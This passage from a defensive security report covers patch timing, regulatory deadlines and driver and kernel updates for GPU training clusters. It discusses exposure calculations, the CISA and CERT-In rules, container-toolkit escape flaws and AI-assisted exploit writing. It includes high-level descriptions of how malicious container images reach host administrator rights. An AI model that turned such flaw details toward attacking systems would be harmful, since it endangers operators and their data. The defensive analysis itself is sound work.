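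Fleets often have some machines that stay unpatched long after a flaw is disclosed. *CyberBinGym* (2026) cites a study of Heartbleed, a severe 2014 flaw in encryption software, which found that 3% of the HTTPS sites among the top million were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure. The same share of a 4,000-host fleet would be 120 hosts. Across the organisations that Qualys monitors, nearly 12% of the affected machines still had critical, known-exploited flaws unpatched after 90 days.

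A small share of unpatched hosts is more dangerous when training jobs are large, because each job runs on many hosts. If 5% of hosts are unpatched and a scheduler assigns a job to 64 hosts at random, the job has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, chance of reaching at least one unpatched host. An attacker who can submit such a job hardly needs to know which hosts are unpatched.

One compromised host can also make others easier to attack, which a simple count of host-days ignores. Faghani models this as a network in which each connection, such as a shared administrator password or an open network route, has a strength. In a simulation of 260 systems joined through a few hubs, the risk score was 0.66 after doubling the capacity to fix flaws, 0.83 after weakening the connections by 60%, and 0.62 after doing both. These results fit poorly with the abstract's claim that, in networks of this kind, separating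 systems can limit the spread better than faster fixing alone. The simulation's settings did not come from a real organisation, so the results support using both measures but cannot settle which one a lab should buy first.

### Several flaws at once

A fleet is usually exposed to more than one flaw at a time. Suppose 12 relevant advisories appear each year and each opens a 56.5-day window of exposure. The average number of windows open at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of each window (Little's law in queueing theory), which gives 12 × 56.5 / 365, or about 1.9.

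If advisories arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number of open windows follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that none is open is exp(−1.86), or about 16%, so at least one is open about 84% of the time. During that time, a working exploit exists and the fleet is in the state that Arbaugh and colleagues called vulnerable, even though the operator eventually installs every fix.

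Shortening the windows reduces this share slowly. Cutting the vendor's delay to 10 days brings it to 70%, and halving the rollout as well brings it to 58%. For the fleet to have no open window 90% of the time, each window could last only about 3.2 days, less than half the testing period in the example.

Vendors often publish several flaws in one bulletin. If the same 12 flaws arrive in four evenly spaced bulletins of three, the average number of open windows stays at 1.9, but at least one is open only 62% of the time. If one flaw arrived every month instead, each window would still be open when the next one began, so the fleet would always be exposed. Bulletins also save work when a single update fixes all their flaws.

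The calculation assumes that the operator can start every rollout on time. Twelve rollouts of 20 days take 240 days a year, so one team can run them one after another, though some will have to wait. If AI tools doubled the number of flaws found, 24 separate rollouts would take 480 days. Faghani states that a backlog stays stable only while new work arrives more slowly than the organisation can complete it. Past that point, the waiting time in the formula keeps growing, and the operator has to combine updates, run rollouts in parallel or leave some flaws open.

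### Testing the assumptions

Reachability can change the result more than any improvement in speed. N should include only vulnerable hosts that an attacker can reach. Suppose a compensating control blocks access to 90% of the 4,000 hosts on day 2. Those 3,600 hosts contribute 5,400 host-days and the other 400 contribute 18,600, so the total falls from 186,000 to 24,000, a cut of 87%. The window until the last reachable host is patched is still 56.5 days. If the attacker needs only one host, a control has to cover every host to shorten that window. The control must also block the attack, and an operator who assumes it does without testing it can calculate little or no exposure while hosts remain exposed.

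The formula also assumes that an exploit always arrives, which greatly overstates the danger from most flaws. Qualys counted 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and classed 357 of them, or 0.74%, as remotely exploitable, with working exploit code and known attacks. At that rate, a fleet with 12 advisories a year would face one such flaw about every 11 years. That rate is too low for a training cluster, though, because it excludes flaws that need local access and can miss an exploit used quietly against one target. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack, while many attacks rely on unpublished code.

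A more cautious estimate for local flaws comes from tests by Xiao and colleagues, in which the strongest model built full exploits for eight of 21 Windows kernel flaws. If the same share of the 12 advisories became exploitable immediately, the fleet would be exposed to at least one working exploit about 51% of the time. This is a guess, because it applies results from Windows to different software, and stronger models would raise the figure. The operator also doesn't know in advance which flaws will prove harmless.

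*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) studied 350 campaigns by advanced attack groups between 2008 and 2020. It found that a company could have installed only the 12% of possible updates that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities without significantly changing its odds of compromise. This gives no reason to ignore the 12 advisories in the example, and the campaigns took place before AI models could write exploits.

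Some host-days are also more dangerous than others. The phf intrusions came in a wave months after disclosure. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that one formula could describe how reported incidents accumulated over time for phf and two other flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites research in which releasing a patch made attacks more frequent in the short run. If automated attackers now start within hours, the most dangerous days may fall before the server maker has shipped a patch. An operator could give those days extra weight, though nobody has measured the right weights for training clusters.

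For a zero-day, e is negative and the first formula adds days that no patching speed could have removed, so the operator should set e to zero and record the earlier exposure separately. Qualys reports that attackers used Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, for 30 days before disclosure. An average organisation with about 400 affected machines accumulated some 33,000 exposure-days, 36% of them before disclosure. Another 44% came after day 23, when more than half of the machines were already fixed.

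Operators can easily set day 0 too late. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that developers had patched 97.1% of 26,803 vulnerabilities before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. If the advisory in the 4,000-host example came 18 days after the public fix, an operator who started counting at the advisory would record 116,000 host-days and miss another 70,000.

The choice of starting date can also remove whole cases from the count. *Aftershock* found 397 combinations of a flaw and an Android kernel branch that were exposed for some time when counting from the public fix, but only 188 when counting from disclosure. Of those 188, 82 still had no patch when the study ended. An average over completed repairs would have omitted these 82, although they may turn out to be the longest exposures. An operator's own figures also need to include every unfixed host, with its exposure counted up to the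 present day.

Public databases can supply few of the dates needed for this calculation. In the records of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated fix for only 15.7%. About nine in ten of those dates came from Red Hat or Microsoft, so they are little help to an operator with firmware. Most of the exploitation dates were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of them fell on days when a whole batch was added. A listing in KEV, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, therefore gives only the latest possible date for the start of exploitation.

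The operator has to log the other dates itself: when the fix for each server model arrived, when testing ended and when each host began running the corrected version. If the exploit date is unknown, it is reasonable to assume the exploit took no time to appear. If it actually took 12 hours, this assumption overstates the exposure in the example by about 1%.

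## Deciding what to patch first and by when

When vendors publish fixes faster than a security team can install them, the team has to triage, deciding which to install first before it knows which flaws attackers will use.

### Six questions in order

The operator first checks whether the fleet contains the affected component in an affected version. If it doesn't, there is nothing to patch. This check is harder for firmware because server makers use their own version numbers.

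Next, the operator checks who can reach the flaw. Every job on a host can usually send commands to the GPU driver, but a BMC should accept connections only from the management network. What an attacker would gain matters as much. A flaw that can only crash a server delays training, while one that gives control of the kernel exposes the weights in memory.

The fourth question is whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. If so, the operator should patch sooner and look for an intruder, because a patch doesn't remove one. A lack of known attacks is much weaker evidence that the operator can wait, now that someone can write an exploit within hours.

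The operator then asks whether it can install a fix. For firmware, it may not be able to for weeks. Finally, it asks what will protect the hosts until the fix is installed. This question matters even when a fix is ready, because testing and rollout also take time.

### The deadlines in CISA's directive

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, uses some of these questions to set deadlines. It replaced *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a company that sells vulnerability scanners, the old directive gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the catalogue and six months to fix older ones, regardless of where the affected machine was.

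The new deadlines depend on four yes-or-no factors, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

- **Public exposure:** unauthenticated or untrusted parties can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- **KEV status:** the flaw is in the catalogue.
- **Automation:** attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it.
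- **Technical impact:** control is total if the attacker fully controls the vulnerable software or can read everything on the system. Otherwise it is partial.

CISA publishes the last three factors for each numbered vulnerability, but each agency must work out which of its own machines are exposed. The factors combine as follows.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
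|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade or rebuild | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade or rebuild | 14 days |

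A flaw that meets any three of the factors has a three-day deadline. If a flaw gives an attacker total control but is not exposed, automatable or listed in KEV, the fix can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. Tenable's guide wrongly gives three days for every KEV flaw with total control. The error matters for internal systems, because the deadline is 14 days if the flaw is neither exposed nor automatable.

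Deadlines change with the facts. Taking a machine off the internet can lengthen its deadline, and a new KEV listing can shorten it.

Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in. CISA's recommended timetable, as described by Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, starts when the flaw enters KEV. Within two hours, the agency identifies the affected systems and sets up communications that don't depend on them. Within 24 hours, it saves evidence, applies critical patches and begins containment. It spends the second day analysing the evidence and produces a report by the end of the third. Evidence in memory disappears when a machine loses power, so on a GPU server the operator must collect it before the cold reset that activates new firmware.

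The directive binds US federal civilian agencies, which must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. It excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It applies to contractors only through their contracts, but FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, is imposing matching rules on cloud providers. Private AI labs do not have to follow the directive, but CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation.

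### Three flaws in a training cluster

Suppose a lab applies the directive to three invented flaws, none of them in KEV.

The first vulnerability is in the GPU driver on internal servers and lets any job take control of the host's kernel. An attacker needs an account to exploit it, so we assume CISA has marked it as not automatable. The lab may leave it unpatched until the next major upgrade.

The second flaw lets anyone who can connect to a BMC skip the login. The BMCs are on an isolated network, but the attack is easy to automate once an attacker is connected. The deadline is 60 days.

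The third flaw is in a scheduler interface that the lab has left open to the internet. Outsiders can submit jobs without logging in, and a program can find and attack such interfaces automatically. The lab has three days to patch it. Taking the interface off the internet extends the deadline to 60 days, but an intruder may already have entered by then. The lab should therefore check for an intrusion, although the directive requires forensic triage only for flaws in KEV.

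| Flaw | Deadline under the directive | After a KEV listing | If untrusted code on a host counts as public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver, internal servers | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days, or 3 if automatable |
| BMC, isolated network | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days, if a host can reach the BMC |
| Scheduler interface, open to the internet | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days |

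The deadlines for the driver and the BMC are too long for a lab that fears state attackers, and the driver's deadline has no limit in days. If an exploit appears after 12 hours and all 4,000 hosts in the earlier example stay unpatched until the deadline, a 60-day limit allows 238,000 host-days of exposure, compared with 10,000 for a three-day limit.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) gives CISA's reason for this emphasis, which is that intruders already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak configurations rather than product flaws. Against them, CISA recommends dividing the network, hardening configurations and using stronger logins. Kernel flaws matter more on a training cluster, which gives many users and programs local access, though CISA's reasoning may well hold for a typical government office. Past attacks are also a poor guide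 now that models can write local exploits with little effort.

A lab can correct for this by counting a machine as exposed whenever untrusted code can run on it or reach it, as in the last column of the table. CERT/CC's definition arguably already covers a cloud host where anyone can rent a virtual machine. A lab can also adopt FedRAMP's rule that providers must assume a flaw is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. With both changes, the driver flaw has a three-day deadline.

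The drawback is that nearly every serious flaw on a GPU host then becomes urgent, and a 20-day rollout can't meet a three-day deadline. The lab would have to patch the hosts that run the most outside code first and restrict who can submit jobs to the rest. The stricter rule still seems better than one that lets the fix wait for the next upgrade.

### India's 12-hour limit and the British warning

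India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, pays more attention to internal systems. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (25 May 2026) sets a 12-hour deadline for known exploited flaws in internet-facing systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*, the deadline also applies to "crown-jewel" systems, a term that would fit a cluster holding valuable weights.

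The Hacker News (2026) lists the other limits. Organisations have one day to patch critical flaws exposed to the outside and five days for high-severity flaws. They also have one day for exploited flaws on internal systems, unless they have put other protections in place and documented them. Critical internal flaws on high-value systems have a three-day limit. That limit would probably cover the GPU driver flaw that CISA's directive leaves until the next upgrade.

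CERT-In describes these limits as indicative, and the lawyers quoted by Mondaq note that no statutory rule-making power backs the document. An organisation can also meet the 12-hour limit by containing the flaw instead of patching it. Where no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolating the system, restricting access, disabling the feature or monitoring more closely. For firmware, only such measures can realistically be completed within 12 hours.

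The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more concerned about the number of fixes. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warns in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* that AI tools will uncover old flaws faster than before and that organisations should prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" across open-source and commercial software. If he is right, an operator that gives every fix a short deadline will soon miss many of those deadlines.

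CISA lets agencies postpone most fixes. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an analysis of one civilian agency in which 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one agencies could meet.

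Others doubt that agencies can manage even three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline today, and he expects such deadlines to be common. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. This is a serious gap because an operator waiting on a server maker for a patch can miss the deadline without having done anything wrong.

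Recent patching data supports the doubters. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA's summary of Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That median is 14 times the new deadline, even though these organisations knew that attackers were using the flaws. The figures cover many kinds of organisation, so they don't predict how fast a well-staffed lab could patch.

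### Why KEV and exploitability ratings are weak signals here

A KEV listing is a good reason to hurry, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting a flaw in AI infrastructure. CISA can list a flaw only after somebody detects an attack and reports it. An attack on a popular web application leaves traces at hundreds of victims, while a state that uses a driver flaw once, against one lab, may leave traces only there. Few organisations run tools that would detect an attack on a BMC. The catalogue also uses public vulnerability numbers, so it can't include a flaw that a vendor or cloud provider fixes without requesting one.

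The official deadline can come late even for flaws that attackers use widely. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until 29 October to deal with the flaws. That was eight days after PHP released the fixes and 12 days after the first known attempt to exploit them.

Anthropic's Windows tests showed that vendors' exploitability ratings reflect the effort a person would need to exploit a flaw, not the effort a model would need. A low rating may still mean that an exploit costs more to develop, but it no longer justifies leaving a kernel flaw unpatched for a month.

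CERT-In and some security researchers also recommend the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its scores are updated with real-world data, so they can rise before a flaw is listed in KEV. But they estimate exploitation anywhere in the world, so a flaw that interests only the few attackers who want model weights could score low and still be the most dangerous one in the fleet. A lab can use EPSS and KEV to move a flaw up the queue, but it should choose the flaw's starting place based on reach and control.

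### The case for waiting

Patches can be faulty. A bad driver can crash training jobs, and a bad firmware image can leave a server unable to start. An operator who waits a few weeks can let others find these faults first.

Beattie and colleagues turned this choice into a model in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). The expected cost of installing a patch on a given day has two parts:

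**Expected cost = chance of an undiscovered fault × cost of a faulty patch + chance of a break-in before that day × cost of a break-in**

The risk that a patch is faulty falls over time as other users report problems, while the risk of a break-in rises as attackers start to exploit the flaw. The best day to install is the first one on which waiting another day would add more risk of a break-in than it removes in risk of a fault. Beattie and colleagues used the histories of real patches to suggest 10 and 30 days after release as good times to install.

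We can use invented numbers to illustrate how faster exploits change this result. Suppose a new patch has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and that chance halves with each week of testing by others. A serious fault would cost the lab $2 million in lost training, and theft of the weights would cost $1 billion. Waiting one day then saves about $9,400 in expected damage from faults, and each further day saves a little less.

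If the exploit takes 30 days to appear, waiting until day 30 to patch adds no risk of theft, and by then the chance of an undiscovered fault in the patch is below 0.3%. If the exploit appears within 12 hours, the best day to patch depends on how likely an attack is. With a one-in-a-million daily chance of theft through this flaw, each day's delay has an expected cost of $1,000, so the best time is around day 23. At one in 100,000, the expected daily cost is $10,000, and the lab should install the patch on the first day.

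Nobody knows the true daily chance, and the result varies widely across plausible values. The model still shows why a fixed 30-day wait made sense when exploits were slow to arrive, and why it is now hard to justify for a lab with valuable weights. Waiting also helps less when few others run the same hardware, because there are fewer people to find the faults.

CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* takes Mandiant's mean time to exploit of minus seven days as evidence that exploitation typically comes before the patch, but the mean could be negative even if most exploitation came after it. If exploitation did typically come first, installing patches promptly would prevent less harm, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

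The lab can also stage the rollout, installing the patch on a few hosts and watching them before patching the rest. Suppose it tries the patch on 40 of its 4,000 hosts for one day, and this reveals 80% of serious faults. If the cost of a fault is proportional to the number of hosts affected, the expected damage from faults falls from $100,000 to about $21,000. However, the other 3,960 hosts stay exposed for one more day. With the same $1 billion loss from theft, the trial is worthwhile unless the daily chance of theft is above about one in 12,600.

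A trial on 40 hosts may miss faults that appear only when thousands of GPUs work together, and its benefit shrinks if it catches fewer than 80% of faults. The test hosts should therefore run real training work. If attackers are already using the flaw, as they might with the exposed scheduler, the lab can take the interface offline during the trial. If it can't, it should patch every host at once and accept the risk of a fault.

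## Patching GPU drivers, container toolkits and the host kernel

A lab can usually patch the GPU driver, container toolkit and host kernel without waiting for a server maker, even on a rented virtual machine. Most of the delay therefore comes from its own testing and rollout. These layers are also the easiest for untrusted code to reach, because every container that uses a GPU depends on all three.

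### How a container gets a GPU

A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel. The kernel limits which files, processes and devices they can see. To use a GPU, a program in a container needs access to the device and to libraries that match the driver in the host's kernel. Whoever builds a container image can't know which driver version each host will run, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds both when the container starts.

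The toolkit does this through hooks, small programs that run at set points in a container's life. Wiz describes one that runs with administrator rights on the host, after the container's files are in place but before the host has finished confining the container to them. The hook works with files and settings from the image. If an attacker built the image and the hook accepts a malicious file or setting, the attacker gains administrator rights on the host.

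Once the container is running, its programs send requests to the driver, which runs in the host's kernel and serves every container on the machine. A memory error in the driver can therefore let one job take control of the kernel and every other job on the host. A flaw elsewhere in the kernel can have the same effect. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach other customers.

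### Three flaws in the container toolkit

In September 2024 Wiz reported a container toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA, which released a fix the same month. An attacker could exploit the flaw with a malicious container image to reach the host's files and take over the machine.

The fix was incomplete, and a malicious image could still reach the host's files in a similar way. In February 2025 NVIDIA released a second fix for this vulnerability, CVE-2025-23359.

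An incomplete fix leaves hosts vulnerable, but the operator's records show that the patch latency has ended. A lab that took 20 days to roll out each of the two fixes would have logged two 20-day latencies, although its hosts would have been vulnerable continuously for about five months. The first fix can also help attackers, because they can use patch diffing to find the new check they have to get around.

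An operator can't tell from version numbers whether a patch fully fixed a flaw. Once researchers have published a safe test for the flaw, the operator can run it on a patched test host. The operator should also check later bulletins for new flaws in the same component. If a new patch corrects an earlier one, the operator should count the latency from the original date.

Wiz reported the third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in May 2025 and named it NVIDIAScape. A privileged hook accepted settings from the container image, which let the image's author run code on the host. Wiz published a working demonstration on 17 July, two days after NVIDIA's bulletin, and the CVE record appeared the same day (MITRE, 2025). An operator whose scanner relies on CVE records would have learned of the flaw when the exploit was already public.

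A day later, CISA added its assessment to the record, listing the vulnerability as having no known exploitation, not automatable, and total in technical impact. Under CISA's 2026 directive, operators could wait until the next major upgrade to patch an internal host with such a vulnerability, even though anyone could copy the attack from a web page. Wiz advised operators to start with hosts that run untrusted or public images, and to check which hosts use the toolkit.

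Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could turn off the faulty hook with a configuration setting. In the 4,000-host example, a fix on day 0 followed by seven days of testing and a 20-day rollout leaves 60,000 exposed host-days if the exploit appears on day 2. Turning off the hook on every host by day 2 would reduce that to zero. The hook helps containers built for a newer version of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs) run on an older driver, so turning it off may break some of those containers.

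Many clusters install the toolkit through the GPU Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, the software that runs containers across many servers. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the add-on as affected, but MITRE's record stops at 25.3.0. Checking the toolkit's own version is safer, since version 1.17.8 contains the fix.

### The rise in driver flaws during 2026

NVIDIA publishes its driver fixes in bulletins that cover several flaws at once. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October of that year listed six.

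Reports differ slightly on the number of flaws listed in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15. The higher figure seems right, because ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* names 13 in the display driver and TechRadar mentions two more in vGPU software, which lets virtual machines share a GPU. The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-24187, which NVIDIA scored 8.8 out of 10, is a use-after-free, meaning the driver keeps using memory it has already released.

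On 30 September NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in one bulletin. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports the severity of those in the display driver, and DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* shows how the flaws are divided between the driver and vGPU software.

| Bulletin | Flaws in the display driver | Rated high | Rated medium | Flaws in vGPU software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
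| May 2026 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 September 2026 | 98 | 63 | 35 | 16 |

The only flaw that NVIDIA rated critical in September, CVE-2026-47574, was in the part of the vGPU software that runs beside the hypervisor, so on rented machines the cloud provider has to patch it. The number of flaws in the display driver rose more than sevenfold from May to September. The share rated high severity barely changed, from 62% to 64%, so high-severity flaws increased about as fast as the total.

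AI tools are an obvious possible cause, but NVIDIA's public records don't establish that they are, and neither Security NEXT nor DonanımHaber reports an explanation from the company. Automated tools had helped find flaws in NVIDIA's products before September, since its list of outside finders credits Tencent's Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine together with human researchers.

NVIDIA's vulnerability records also have a field for how each flaw was found. The entry is "UNKNOWN" for one of the May driver flaws, according to its record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database. The NVIDIAScape record has the same entry, even though NVIDIA knew that Wiz had reported that flaw. The field therefore doesn't reliably show whether AI was used. An internal audit or a backlog of fixes could also have produced one very large bulletin.

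A later bulletin, Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), reports ten flaws published on 24 November, but they affect NVIDIA's systems for robots and industrial machines, so they do not help settle whether the rise will continue.

Installing fixes for 98 driver flaws takes an operator no more work than for 13, because one update fixes them all. But more flaws make an early exploit more likely. Suppose a model has an independent one-in-20 chance of exploiting each flaw rated high. The chance of at least one working exploit is 34% for the May bulletin and 96% for September's. The one-in-20 rate is hypothetical, and conservative compared with the rate of eight in 21 that Xiao and colleagues measured on Windows.

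Attackers could also start work before the bulletin came out. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* notes that the Windows driver containing the May fixes dates from 28 April, about three weeks before the bulletin. The CVE records followed on 26 May, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), so patch latency for that driver began four weeks before the records appeared. Linux drivers have their own release dates, which the operator should log. NVIDIA publishes the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver for recent GPUs, which makes patch diffing much easier than with the closed Windows files in Anthropic's test.

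A driver released with its security bulletin can still arrive after a public exploit. On 7 September, *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reported a public exploit for an unfixed NVIDIA flaw. It is unclear whether the September drivers fix the flaw, so operators should ask NVIDIA before treating it as patched.

### How computing centres ranked the May flaws

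Assessments of the same May flaws differed widely. Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 low and noted that an attacker needs local access. Vulners displays an EPSS score of 0.0002, which means a two in 10,000 chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. Research computing centres, where many people run their own programs on shared machines, took the flaws much more seriously.

OSG is a consortium that shares computing capacity among US research institutions. Its advisory of 18 May, *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), rated the flaws high and asked sites to prioritize shared GPU systems, multi-user machines, GPU worker nodes, and systems that run outside code. Two days later, its European counterpart EGI called for urgent action on worker nodes, in EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities* (2026). Training clusters are used in the same way,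 so these ratings suit them better than the low scores do.

Some operators had trouble finding out whom to ask about patching. Someone responsible for Dell servers on a financial firm's isolated network posted *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* on NVIDIA's developer forum, asking whether patching was mandatory there, since exploiting the flaw requires local access. Dell's support staff had sent them to NVIDIA, but they had no NVIDIA support licence.

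An isolated network keeps outsiders away from a training cluster, but the cluster still has many local users. It therefore needs patches sooner than a server that runs only a few trusted programs, which can probably wait for a planned maintenance date.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two Linux kernel flaws that threatened every system relying on a shared kernel in the spring of 2026. In late April, the team Xint Code published one of them, Copy Fail, which it had found with an AI scan in about an hour. A 732-byte script gave a local user full administrator rights on nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers and flood other systems with traffic.

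Almost every unpatched training server would have been vulnerable, so checking versions would have ruled out very few hosts. Whether such a script also works from inside a container depends on which kernel functions the container can use. An operator can block functions that its jobs don't need, but must do so in advance, because testing a new restriction on a large training job can take longer than the attackers need to attack.

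The second flaw, Dirty Frag, became public about a week later. Researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributors so they could prepare patches together. Others had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

We can estimate how much exposure the broken embargo added for the fleet of 4,000 hosts. Suppose the details leaked on day 0, a working exploit followed on day 1 and the patches arrived on day 5, as planned. If the lab needs one day for testing and five for the rollout, the fleet accumulates 30,000 exposed host-days. Had the embargo held, the details and the patches would have come out together on day 5 and the exploit on day 6, just as the lab finished testing. With the same testing and rollout times, the total would have been 10,000 host-days.

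Embargoes may become harder to keep as more people search the same code with similar tools. When Himanshu Anand, the researcher whose React exploit took 30 minutes, reported a serious flaw in an online shop, he learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The Decoder also reports his advice that administrators install patches at once instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance date. That advice would not have helped in the first days of Dirty Frag. A lab with no patch to install can stop accepting jobs from less trusted users, move those jobs into virtual machines, or disable the affected part of the kernel if training doesn't need it.

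When the patch does arrive, a live patch can avoid the reboot if the distributor provides one, but it doesn't update the GPU driver.

A full kernel update can also stop the GPU driver from loading. The driver includes a kernel module, which is code that the kernel loads while running, and this module must be rebuilt for each new kernel version. If the build fails, the server restarts without working GPUs, and a hurried administrator may return it to the old, vulnerable kernel. The operator should therefore test the new kernel and driver together. In an emergency, it may be faster to rebuild the current driver version for the new kernel than to update the driver as well.

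### Updating the driver

The steps below follow ordinary practice on Linux servers. NVIDIA maintains several driver branches, so the operator first has to choose one. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the fixed Linux versions for May as 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. A lab already on the 580 branch would normally install 580.159.03, because it changes less than a move to 595 and needs less testing. If NVIDIA no longer fixes the lab's branch, the lab has to move to a supported one, preferably before the next emergency.

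The fixed driver version also depends on the product. TechRadar told Linux users to install 590.48.01, but ASCII.jp lists that version only for GeForce, NVIDIA's gaming cards. For Tesla, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, ASCII.jp lists the same versions as AhnLab. On the 580 branch, it gives 580.126.09 as the fixed version for GeForce and 580.159.03 for Tesla. An operator who installed the GeForce version on data-centre servers would record them as fixed while they were still vulnerable.

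A newer driver can generally run programs built for an older CUDA version, including those in containers, which usually carry their own CUDA libraries. Problems are more likely when a program needs a newer CUDA version than the driver supports. Staying within a driver branch avoids most compatibility problems. On servers whose GPUs communicate through switch chips, the operator must also update the service that manages those switches, because its version has to match the driver's.

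The operator then tests whether training still produces the right numbers. It can run a short job on the old and new drivers with the same data and random seed, and compare the loss (the model's measured error) at each step. The losses may differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, because the driver contains a compiler and some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order. The operator first runs the job twice on the old driver to measure the normal variation. If the new driver's losses differ by more than that, the operator needs to explain the difference before continuing the rollout.

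Large jobs also depend on collective communication, in which the GPUs combine their results, for example by adding up the corrections each has calculated for the model. The operator should test these operations for correctness and speed across several hosts on the real network, because a test on one server can pass even if the new driver no longer works properly with the network cards.

Some faults appear only after hours of use. Tom's Guide's *New Nvidia bug is killing SSDs* reports that two GeForce driver releases in November 2026 wrote as much as 30 GB an hour to a log file. At that rate, a server would write 720 GB a day, and a ten-minute test of numerical results would probably miss the fault. The bug affected consumer software for Windows, but it is a good reason to run the test hosts for a day and watch their disks and memory as well as the training loss. The suggested remedy was to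 go back to an earlier driver, but an operator needs to check first that the earlier version contains the security fixes.

Once the tests have passed, the operator drains each host and stops everything that uses the driver, including monitoring programs, because the old kernel module cannot be unloaded while it is in use. The operator then installs the new driver, loads the new module and restarts the services. A reboot is often simpler, and it is necessary if the kernel has changed. Hosts that work on the same job should change together, because the operator probably hasn't tested a job spread across two driver versions.

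Before a host takes new work, the operator compares the driver version reported by the kernel with the one in the bulletin, and runs a short GPU job. The required version changes with each bulletin. For the 580 branch, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* gave 580.95.05 as the fixed version in an earlier round of patches, but that version was too old by May 2026. A compliance check that checks only for "the 580 branch" would still accept it.

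### Hosts that look patched

The most common failure is probably a host that has the new package on disk and the old code in memory. Administrators install an update during working hours, intend to reboot later and forget, or a long job keeps the host busy for weeks. An inventory that reads only the list of installed packages will count the host as fixed. The evidence that the operator needs is different for each component:

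| Component | Misleading sign of a fix | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | A new kernel on disk | The version of the running kernel, plus any active live patches |
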